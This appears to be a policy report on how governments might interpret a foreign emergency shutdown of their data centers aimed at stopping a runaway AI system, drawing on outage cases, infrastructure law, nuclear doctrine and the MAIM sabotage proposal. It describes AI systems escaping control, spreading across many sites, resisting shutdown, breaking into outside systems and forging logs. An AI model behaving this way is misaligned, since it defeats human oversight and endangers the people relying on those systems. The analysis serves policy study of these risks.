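# How Host States Might Perceive Foreign Disabling of Their Data Centers

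## What an emergency shutdown across a border is, and what the host can see

In an emergency shutdown across a border, one state (the acting state) disables computers in another (the host state) to stop a dangerous AI system. The host's government may know nothing about the AI system, or may not believe what it hears about it, so it may see the shutdown as sabotage or the start of a war.

In a hypothetical case, a large data center outside a capital city stops working at nine on a Friday evening. Government websites stop loading, officials lose their email, and some hospitals turn people away because digital identity cards no longer work. Nobody at the defense ministry is sure which of its systems ran in the building. The operator has sent its customers one line about a technical problem. The head of government has called a meeting for ten o'clock and expects to hear whether this is a fault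 or an attack.

Much of that scene comes from two real accidents. The email, the hospitals and the identity cards are from a battery fire at South Korea's state data center in Daejeon in September 2025 (The Independent, *South Korea raises cyber threat alert after datacentre fire cripples government services*, 2025). The one-line message is from that November, when a cooling failure near Chicago halted the futures markets of the exchange company CME Group, whose clients learned only of "technical issues" (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

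### Whose computers are in the building

*Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. The facility holds servers, storage and network equipment, plus the cooling and backup power that keep them running. The largest sites, which the industry calls hyperscale, have at least 5,000 servers and draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

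Data centers differ in who owns and uses the machines. Some companies run a data center only for themselves. In colocation, several companies put their own servers in a landlord's building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. In a cloud data center, customers rent computing power instead of owning servers. The provider's software divides its machines among the customers' workloads (the programs and data they run) and moves those workloads around as demand changes. One machine might hold a bank's records, a ministry's payroll and part of an AI system, and shutting it down would stop all of them. Sharing is now the usual arrangement. Third-party sites and services carry more workloads than company-owned data centers for the first time, according to the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026).

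Neighboring tenants may also be rivals. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe American and Chinese companies leasing space in the same building from landlords who rarely advertise who their other tenants are. The operator is often foreign as well. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Several governments can assert a claim over one site: the one where it stands, the one where the operator has its headquarters, and the one whose citizens' data it stores. A site is a third-country data center when the host is neither the acting state nor the state whose company or government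 owns or uses the site.

A host government with an hour to work out what it has lost may first have to ask a foreign company for its customer list.

### Why a state would act abroad

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Researchers disagree about how severe the situation must be to qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the strict definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires only that human oversight fail to constrain the system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It also found no clear thresholds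 for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) has since proposed five warning levels above normal operation, and at the highest of them corrective measures no longer work. But this scale comes from a think tank, and an acting state could be certain that a system had crossed a threshold when the host had never accepted that one existed.

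The sensible first step is to ask the host to switch the machines off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system that is confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward". The owner of the building can do it best. A foreign state would have a reason to act alone if the host refused, could not find the right machines in time, or was running the system itself and did not think it dangerous.

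International lawyers disagree about a doctrine that covers a similar case. Some hold that a state may use force against an armed group on foreign soil, without the consent of the government there, if the group has carried out an armed attack and that government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) discusses the doctrine in relation to AI and acknowledges that it is controversial. A host that rejects the doctrine has no reason to see the shutdown as anything but a violation of its territory. Gruetzemacher also calls unilateral action a violation, writing that because an AI system can entrench itself globally, dealing with it will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

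Disabling one site may also not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the dangerous activity may run through several systems and organizations, in which case switching off the original system may not stop it. Gruetzemacher expects the number of sites to jump abruptly from one to many, because a system that requires disabling more than one is unlikely to be running in just two or three. A host that would put one outage down to bad luck would not do so if a dozen data centers went dark on the same evening.

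The most extreme measures are those that *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines for an AI that has already spread worldwide. They include a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion far above the ground can produce and which damages electronics over a wide area. In principle, a single state could carry out such measures quickly. The countries underneath would be very unlikely to see a nuclear explosion as a safety measure.

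### What each method looks like from inside

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a large data center is hard to hide and depends on equipment such as cooling systems, transformers and generators, whose loss can take a whole computing cluster offline. Broadly, a foreign state could cut power or cooling, cut the network links, interfere with software, get a supplier to withdraw its service, or attack the site physically. What the host would see in each case must be inferred, and ordinary outages are the closest guide.

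| Method | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or cooling | Heat or supply alarms; servers shut down; staff suspect equipment | Engineers find what failed, and perhaps not why | Investigators look for tampering; the root cause may still be open |
| Cutting network links | Machines run normally but nobody outside can reach them | Technicians find a break or a faulty setting | Traffic moves to other routes; a repeat failure suggests intent |
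| Interfering with software | Jobs stop or return errors while power and cooling look fine | Restarts fail; security agencies join the operator | Specialists may find an intruder's traces, some of them old |
| Supplier cut-off | Accounts or services stop, possibly with a notice | Officials ask whether a foreign government ordered it | Supplier and government may give conflicting accounts |
| Physical attack | Explosions or fire, perhaps casualties | Debris and tracking data point toward a culprit | The host names an attacker and weighs its response |

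Power and cooling failures are the easiest to mistake for accidents. Even people close to the site misjudge them. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports that CME decided against moving to its backup facility in the New York area because the information it had pointed to a brief outage. The markets were down for more than ten hours. A ministry that gets all its information second-hand is unlikely to judge such a failure more accurately.

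Official bodies can contradict each other after a large failure. After the blackout of April 28, 2025 in Spain and Portugal, the Spanish prime minister said that he ruled out no hypothesis. The next day the grid operator provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). That same day, Spain's top criminal court announced an investigation into possible "computer sabotage on critical infrastructure", according to Harding's *Sabotage investigation launched over power blackout that paralysed Spain* (2025). PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout* (2025) reports that the responsible minister told parliament only on May 14 that there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the operator. The European grid operators published their final account of the causes in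 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). A government deciding whether to retaliate would be relying on the early, conflicting accounts.

The Daejeon fire itself disrupted nearly 70 government systems. By that night the authorities had shut down 647 because the other servers in the building risked overheating, The Independent reported. The Korea Times (2025) counted 211 internal government networks among them. An acting state that targets one hall of a data center might likewise not expect the host to switch off the rest as a precaution. The host would presumably blame the attacker for the whole loss.

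When a supplier cuts off service, the host knows almost at once who did it, and the argument is about why. After the United States put sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, press accounts said that Microsoft had blocked his email, but Microsoft insisted that it had never suspended services to the court. An article in Lawfare summed up the episode as "facts contested, risk perceived". The facts were clearer in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new model Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate its users quickly enough, so it turned the model off for every customer in every country. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* treats this as a warning about Canada's own infrastructure, though nobody had touched a machine there. A host looking for a label for such acts will find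 "AI coercion" before it finds "emergency shutdown". Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" to include withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another nation.

After an accident, a site comes back once engineers repair it. But Gruetzemacher argues that containment of an AI system that resists control has to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early would restore the original danger. The acting state would therefore want the site to stay down, and might disable it again after a repair. The host's engineers would be undoing the shutdown without knowing it, and each new failure would look to them like another attack.

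### Five readings

The host can interpret the event as an accident, a crime, sabotage of its AI program, preparation for war, or an emergency shutdown. Choosing among these explanations is part of attribution, which means establishing who caused an incident and saying so.

When a data center fails, an accident is the natural first guess and usually the right one. Accidents tend to leave evidence, so a failure without any invites suspicion. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that technical problems at the CME site began about 12 hours before the outage. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reported that about a week after the outage, the site's owner could say which procedure its staff had failed to follow in draining the cooling towers.

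If the host treats a shutdown as a crime, such as extortion, theft or negligence, it can leave the matter with the police. After the data center fire in Daejeon, police booked four people for negligence within days and raided the data center's offices on the sixth day, according to *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire* (Lee, 2025). Almost a year later, state auditors blamed unlicensed subcontractors who had left the power to the battery rack on (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). Other explanations had spread long before then, even though workers were standing next to the battery when the accident happened. Two days after the fire, the politician Lee Eonju was already complaining about rumors that North Korea had set it to hide a cyberattack, or that the government had burned its own records (Asia Business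 Daily, *Lee Eonju*). The intelligence service also raised the national cyber alert because hackers might exploit the outage.

If the site trains or runs the host's most advanced models, the host is likely to see the shutdown as sabotage of its AI program. A rival gains from the delay whether or not the system was dangerous, so the host has good reason to treat claims of danger as a pretext.

How the host's military interprets a shutdown depends on who else uses the data center. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses data centers that serve both civilian and military users, and whether the data inside them could itself be a lawful target in war. Officers who think of data centers as possible military targets will not assume that one was shut down as a safety measure.

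Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. A first strike is an opening attack meant to weaken an opponent's ability to fight back. Disabling an opponent's military computers would be a reasonable way to begin one, so the loss of a site that serves the armed forces is some evidence, though usually weak, that a first strike is under way. If the host waits and the strike is real, it may lose the forces it needed to respond, but if it acts on a false alarm, it has started the war itself. In a quiet year, accidents are so much more common than wars that waiting is clearly right. During a crisis with the acting state, the same outage is stronger evidence of an attack, and the choice is less clear. The host can also make things worse without using force, for example by putting forces on alert or taking other networks offline. The acting state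 then has to interpret those moves with just as little information.

Of the possible explanations for the disabling, emergency shutdown is the only one the host is unlikely to reach on its own. The state that just disabled its computers has to tell it that the AI system existed, that it was out of control, and that the damage will stop there. This account is also hard to check, because much of the evidence is on the disabled machines and the quickest way to see what the system was doing is to turn it back on.

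### No direct precedent

No state is publicly known to have disabled a data center in another country to stop a dangerous AI system, so a host state would have no known precedent for interpreting such an act. The elements have occurred separately: states have sabotaged each other's facilities, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems the same year.

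The evidence on how a host would react is therefore indirect, and each kind differs from a real emergency shutdown in some way. Past covert sabotage caused real damage and governments had to decide how to respond, but the saboteurs did not claim to be protecting anyone from a runaway AI. When data centers were struck in wartime, the host already knew there was a war. Officials in an exercise do face an AI emergency, but nothing is at stake if they guess wrong. Published doctrine and angry editorials are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the least reliable, since a government has good reason to sound fiercer beforehand than it would be during an actual shutdown.

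## Data centers as critical national infrastructure: designations and declared threats

Critical national infrastructure means facilities that a government has formally listed as essential to the country's security, economy or public services. Britain listed its data centers in 2024, and other governments cover some of theirs under different names. A listing mostly commits the host to help the operator, though an acting state might assume that it commits the host to retaliate. The threats of retaliation are in nuclear doctrines and alliance declarations, which concern military command and the scale of the harm.

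### What governments have listed

On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the listing of data centers as critical national infrastructure, the first addition in almost a decade. In *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help in coordinating the emergency services. The listing covers both the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Ministers presented it partly as reassurance for investors, and the only attackers they spoke of deterring were cyber criminals.

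Parliament is still working on the legal duties that would accompany this designation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers from one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts if a site serves only its owner, according to a UK government factsheet. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords is due to take up the bill again on December 7, 2026. An operator would have 24 hours to send a first notice with little more than its name, the affected service and the incident, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It would have to identify and notify the customers harmed by the incident only after sending the fuller report. If a site failed on a Friday evening, ministers could wait until Saturday evening for the first notice and learn almost nothing new from it.

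The United States has not made data centers a separate critical infrastructure sector. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, and that the government sorts these into 16 sectors. Data centers fall partly under existing sectors such as information technology. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that industry witnesses and experts at a House hearing in April 2026 suggested giving data centers their own sector. Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current arrangement does not settle which agency would lead the response to an attack on one.

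The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, a House bill introduced in May 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security identify which data centers should be treated as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. There were still 16 in August, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, and Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over who would run a new one. Hayden also pointed to a quicker route, a program launched in July 2026 that lets the head of the federal cybersecurity agency add individual companies to the existing sectors. A foreign planner could therefore be relying on outdated information about an AI company's status.

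One American designation does link data centers to the military. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), telling the energy secretary to begin designating certain AI data centers as "critical defense facilities". The order covers data centers located at Energy Department sites or operated in coordination with them. It is meant to secure their electricity and contains no threat against anyone who attacks them. Even so, the designation would make it awkward for an American president to describe the loss of such a facility as a commercial dispute.

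A separate list caused some confusion in August 2026, when the White House cut its inventory of critical and emerging technologies from 18 categories to 14 and dropped data centers and advanced cloud services, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026). TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* reported the change under a headline declaring that data centers, too, had stopped being "critical". The inventory concerns technology policy and does not determine which facilities the government protects. A foreign analyst who saw only the headline could wrongly conclude that the United States no longer treats data centers as critical infrastructure.

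The U.S. Congress requires a classified register of the assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the whole country. An acting state would want to see this list more than any other. It held 1,404 assets in May 2021, and officials ranked 88 of those in the top tier, according to the Congressional Research Service. An earlier, much looser database had grown to 77,069 entries by 2006, including petting zoos and water parks.

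China also does not publish its designations. The State Council's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure*, in force since September 2021, cover important networks and information systems in sectors such as energy, finance, e-government and the defense industry, but do not list data centers as a category. The authority for each sector decides which systems qualify and informs their operators, so a foreign state may not know that a site is designated. The regulations also commit the state to act against threats from abroad. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, the police can freeze the assets of foreigners whose attacks have serious consequences, or impose other sanctions on them. These provisions come closer to a promise of retaliation than anything in the British listing, though the penalties are financial and legal.

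The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 places data center and cloud providers in a sector of "high criticality". They must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, stating whether they suspect a malicious act. A host government in the EU would therefore get a first guess at intent while the provider's engineers may still be looking for the fault. A 2019 EU regulation also allows sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Member states still decide on any military response.

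### Government work in commercial clouds

An acting state can learn little from a designation about who uses the machines, and the host's generals will care more about the users than about the designation. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contracts, which are worth up to $9 billion in total and cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The CIA had chosen the same four companies and IBM in 2020 for a cloud program that serves the American intelligence agencies. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had signed a deal for Amazon to host classified material. Australia announced in 2024 that it would pay Amazon at least 2 billion Australian dollars for a top secret cloud.

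Some of these customers are well separated from everyone else. Amazon runs its regions for American secret and top secret data apart from its public cloud, and the Australian system is to have its own data centers. The Pentagon's security rules for cloud providers require more separation for more sensitive data. At the lower levels, military data can share machines with private customers' data if software keeps them apart. Unclassified national security systems need hardware that only federal government customers use, and classified data needs dedicated infrastructure. But separate servers can still share a building's power and cooling, so a shutdown aimed at the electricity supply could disable military and private systems together.

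Separation is also less reliable where the customer is a foreign government. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud, much of it in the Netherlands and some in Ireland. Microsoft investigated and cut off some services to an Israeli defense ministry unit. If another state had disabled the Dutch site earlier that year for an unrelated reason, it would have damaged an Israeli intelligence operation, and Israel would have had to decide whether the damage was deliberate.

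Companies disclose that they have large military contracts but rarely which data centers they use to fulfill them. Outsiders therefore cannot check some claims, such as Iran's claim in 2026 that a data center it had struck in the Gulf served the US military.

### Entanglement

Civilian, military and nuclear functions are entangled when they share facilities or networks, so that an attack on one also hits another. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how this could turn a conventional war nuclear. The paper focuses on command and control, which includes the satellites, radars and communications that let leaders see an attack coming and give orders to their forces.

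The American satellites that detect missile launches warn of nuclear attack and also help to shoot down conventional missiles. In a conventional war, China might attack the satellites only to get its conventional missiles through. Washington would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and would have to guess why China had attacked.

Acton describes three ways this could lead to nuclear use. Under "misinterpreted warning", the side that loses the satellites concludes that the enemy is blinding it before a nuclear strike. Under "crisis instability", it fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate and is tempted to use its weapons while it can. Third, a state may be counting on its sensors and communications to find enemy nuclear forces or intercept enemy missiles if the war goes nuclear. Once it starts losing those systems, it has a reason to act before what Acton calls the damage-limitation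 window closes. In all three cases, the attacker may have had a limited aim, and the danger arises because the equipment also had nuclear uses.

Acton extended the argument to computer networks in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), adding three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It might mistake spying for sabotage, because defenders who find an intruder's code cannot quickly tell what it was meant to do. Malware might spread by accident from a conventional military system to a nuclear one. Or a third party might carry out the operation, and the victim might blame its main rival. An emergency shutdown by software could create all three risks, since the acting state would be inside the host's networks, using code it might not fully control, when the host was probably focused on someone else.

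In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang examined whether an American conventional campaign could accidentally cripple China's nuclear forces, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation as extremely low. Wu argues that enough of the weapons would survive, that China's leaders would probably keep some emergency link to them, and that the command system is built above all to prevent unauthorized launches. If that link would survive a bombing campaign, the loss of one data center is unlikely to break it.

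The war in Ukraine is also evidence against the stronger versions of the argument. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit radars in Russia's warning system against nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 others destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. Acton's defenders can reply that Russia knew who had attacked and why, and that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If a data center failed without explanation during a standoff between two nuclear powers, the host state would not know who was responsible or why, and its adversary would have nuclear weapons.

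The argument also assumes that a state's nuclear command depends on a commercial data center, which nobody has shown publicly. Militaries have strong reasons to keep those systems separate and duplicated. The worry is better supported for conventional command, logistics and intelligence, where the contracts are public. Losing some of these functions could lead a host to raise its alert level, which would be dangerous if the acting state then raised its own.

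### What states have threatened

The first Trump administration made the broadest American threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The review stated that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It listed as examples attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. Many readers took the first example to include a devastating cyberattack. Under this wording, a data center could be covered both as infrastructure and as part of a nuclear command system.

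The Biden administration replaced the 2018 text in October 2022 with a review that drops the list of examples. Under the newer review, nuclear weapons are still meant to deter non-nuclear attacks, but only "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The administration deliberately did not specify which attacks fall in that range, so that adversaries have to be cautious about any that might.

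Russia's text is more specific. President Putin signed the current version of its nuclear deterrence policy on November 19, 2024, replacing one from 2020. Both versions include, among the conditions for possible nuclear use, enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The Russian word for "action", *vozdeystvie*, is broad enough to include a cyber operation. The 2024 revision mainly changed the threshold for a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. An ordinary Russian data center would not meet the condition on critical sites. One that carried traffic for the nuclear forces might, but Russia would be unlikely to disclose which data centers do so.

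China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. If the policy is credible, it rules out a nuclear response to a shutdown of China's data centers, but not other kinds of response.

NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the clause under which they treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Their 2022 Strategic Concept added that a "single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack. The allies have never published a threshold and decide each case together. A NATO host could therefore ask for help over a disabled data center without knowing whether it would get any. Asking would itself escalate matters, because governments with no connection to the site would have to take a position within days.

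None of these governments has made formal listing as critical infrastructure the trigger for a response. A state that reads a host's doctrine before disabling a data center would want to know whether military command depends on the site and how many people the outage would harm. The host itself may not know these things in the first hours of the outage.

### What South Korea lost in Daejeon

The battery fire at the state data center in Daejeon took 709 systems offline. It broke out on the evening of September 26, 2025 and burned for about 22 hours. The interior ministry first counted 647 systems offline and corrected the figure to 709 on October 9. Staff had compiled the first list without the inventory software, which had also failed.

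This building and the computers in it belonged to the government, which still needed 13 days to count what it had lost. A host that rents space from a foreign cloud company could therefore hardly count its losses in an evening.

By the day of the correction, engineers had restored 193 systems, or 27%. They did not restore the last ones until the end of December. The post office lost its online banking and parcel services just before Chuseok, the autumn holiday when Koreans send each other gifts. The fire also permanently destroyed G-Drive, an online store where about 125,000 officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup because officials had considered it too large to copy. The Ministry of Personnel Management, which had told its staff to keep everything there, lost years of work.

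South Korean President Lee Jae-myung apologized to the public within two days. The country had no attacker to punish and was not in a crisis, so the disruption remained a domestic scandal. If a foreign state had caused it, South Korea's list of grievances would have kept growing for two weeks afterward. Nobody could have promised on the first night that the damage was limited, because its extent was still unknown.

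### Does designation predict retaliation?

The limited record does not show that governments respond harder to attacks on listed sectors than to attacks on anything else, as they would if designation predicted retaliation. Most of that record concerns cyberattacks that destroyed nothing physical.

Finance is one of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for companies tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeatedly flooded the websites of 46 American financial institutions with traffic, locking customers out of their accounts. The public response was the indictment of seven Iranians in 2016. In June 2021, President Biden went further than any statute by giving Putin a list of the 16 sectors and telling him they were off limits to attack. That September, a ransomware gang hit a grain cooperative in Iowa. Food and agriculture is on the list, but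 the gang rejected the cooperative's claim that it was critical infrastructure.

With American elections, by contrast, the Obama administration decided to retaliate and then adjusted the legal categories to match. Obama's existing sanctions order covered harm to critical infrastructure but didn't fit Russia's interference in the 2016 election, so he amended it on December 28, 2016. The next day he expelled 35 Russian officials over the interference. The government designated election systems as critical infrastructure on January 6, 2017.

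Albania's experience comes closest to the loss of a government data center. In July 2022 Iranian hackers attacked its government networks and forced it to shut down its online public services, which by then handled most of the government's dealings with citizens. Prime Minister Edi Rama later said he had considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty. He instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. These responses were unusually severe for a cyberattack, and they came almost two months later, after investigators had established who was responsible.

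These cases are a biased sample. States that attack infrastructure usually choose targets and methods they expect to get away with, so the record contains few of the attacks most likely to provoke a forcible response. An acting state in a hurry to stop an AI system would choose its target by where the system was running, and might hit a site that a more calculating attacker would have avoided.

Designation seems to make it harder for a government to do nothing. Sanctions laws in the United States and the EU refer to critical infrastructure, so officials already have a response available. If a minister has put data centers "on an equal footing" with water and energy, as the UK government did, the opposition will quote those words when one is disabled. Public anger adds to the pressure, as does the operator, which the government has promised to support.

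The pressure on a host government depends partly on what the public knows. A government that privately accepts the acting state's explanation can describe the outage as a technical failure and settle the matter through diplomats, even if it has listed the site as critical infrastructure. It can no longer do this once the acting state announces what it has done.

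## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to sabotage a rival's AI projects

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let the rival use them to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The proposal is about deterrence between rivals, but a host government could also use it to explain why a foreign state had disabled one of its data centers. A state that acted because of a real emergency would have to argue against that explanation.

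### The case for sabotage

The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone possessed it could develop weapons and defenses faster than any other, and might eventually be able to escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use this power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

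Waiting would also be risky, because a small lead could grow quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. Rivals have the means to stop it. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. A rival would therefore attack the project before it is finished. If the leading state expects this, it has less reason to bid for dominance.

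Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) involves attacking first, against a state that may have done nothing yet except train an AI model. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They regard the bid for dominance as aggression and the sabotage as self-defense, but the state whose data center was disabled would probably see the sabotage as aggression and its own AI project as self-defense.

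The methods form a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, which states already practice on each other's AI companies. Next come covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model), and open cyberattacks. Above those are physical attacks on data centers and their power supply. The top of the ladder extends to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. Each step is supposed to give the other side a chance to back down before the next.

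Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep such attacks from turning into a war. Rivals would discuss the ladder in advance, so that each knows roughly which kinds of projects would bring which responses. They would build large AI data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would show which sites were only running chatbots for the public, so that nobody attacked them by mistake. States would also avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that they alarmed rivals.

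A host has reasons to ignore much of this advice. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation lists placing valuable sites near civilians as one way to make a threat of retaliation more believable, because an attack there looks more likely to escalate. Fortifying data centers is also tempting, and it works best against the quieter methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. An emergency shutdown would then also depend on missiles.

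### Why an emergency shutdown looks the same

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's AI project threatens other states' survival if the rival loses control of it, and also if the rival keeps control and the AI is powerful. Both are grounds for sabotaging the same data center, but they are very different accusations to the host, the first of carelessness and the second of being about to win.

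The two dangers may also arrive together. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance. They also consider it a plausible way to lose control, because people would be supervising very little of the work. A state that disabled the data center during a recursion could sincerely be trying to prevent both, and its officials might disagree about which motive was decisive.

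The idea of attacking a data center for the sake of safety is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted to prevent anyone from creating AI that nobody could control, whoever was ahead in the race, but the host state could not infer that motive from the bomb damage.

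A rival gains from the delay whether it meant to sabotage the host's project or to respond to a real emergency, so the host cannot infer the motive from the gain. But the rival always has this reason for sabotage, and real emergencies are rare, so the host would suspect sabotage first.

MAIM sabotage and an emergency shutdown differ in whether the attacker can stay hidden and still achieve its purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. An emergency shutdown does depend on attribution, because the acting state must identify itself to explain its actions to the host.

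### Signs that could tell them apart

Timing is the weakest of the signs a host could look for. In a genuine emergency, the acting state can't choose its moment and might have to move on a holiday or in the middle of trade talks, whereas a saboteur would prefer to strike just before the rival finishes an important model. But a recursion would be the most dangerous moment for both a state responding to an emergency and a saboteur, so both could easily act then. A saboteur could also wait for a minor AI incident at the site and use it as a pretext.

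A host state can learn more from what the attacker leaves alone. A state that wants to stop one AI system has to disable the machines that run it, but has no reason to touch chip factories, researchers or other customers' servers. A state that wants to delay a rival's AI projects for a long time has to hit far more. In one quantitative model, physical strikes could cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In that model, destroying as much as 90% of a country's existing AI computing power achieves little by itself if the country keeps building, because so many new chips arrive each year. Attacks on chip factories add much more delay when they come early, but the victim can win back a large part of the lost time by handing its surviving machines to its leading lab.

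A saboteur who imitates a narrow shutdown gives up most of the delay they could cause, but loses little if they only want to ruin a particular training run at a critical moment. A genuine shutdown can also be broad, because the acting state may have to disable a dozen sites if the AI system has spread.

Reversible damage suggests limited aims, since a state that wanted to cripple its rival would be unlikely to stop at cutting the power. But the host can be sure that the damage was reversible only once the machines are running again, and the acting state wants to keep them off. A saboteur could also make its aims look limited by choosing reversible damage, at a moderate sacrifice. MIRI points out that developers can return to the last good version of a model after an attack on a training run. A reversible attack therefore gains the saboteur only a short delay, though that may be enough in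 a close race.

The acting state could also share evidence, such as logs that show the AI system copying itself to other machines. But logs are easy to forge. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that advanced AI could mimic another country's coding style and communication patterns, which would make forgeries more convincing. The host can check the logs against its own machines if the machines survive, which gives a saboteur with false evidence a reason to destroy them. Even if the evidence is real, the acting state may have obtained it by spying, and its intelligence agencies will not want to show the host how they got in.

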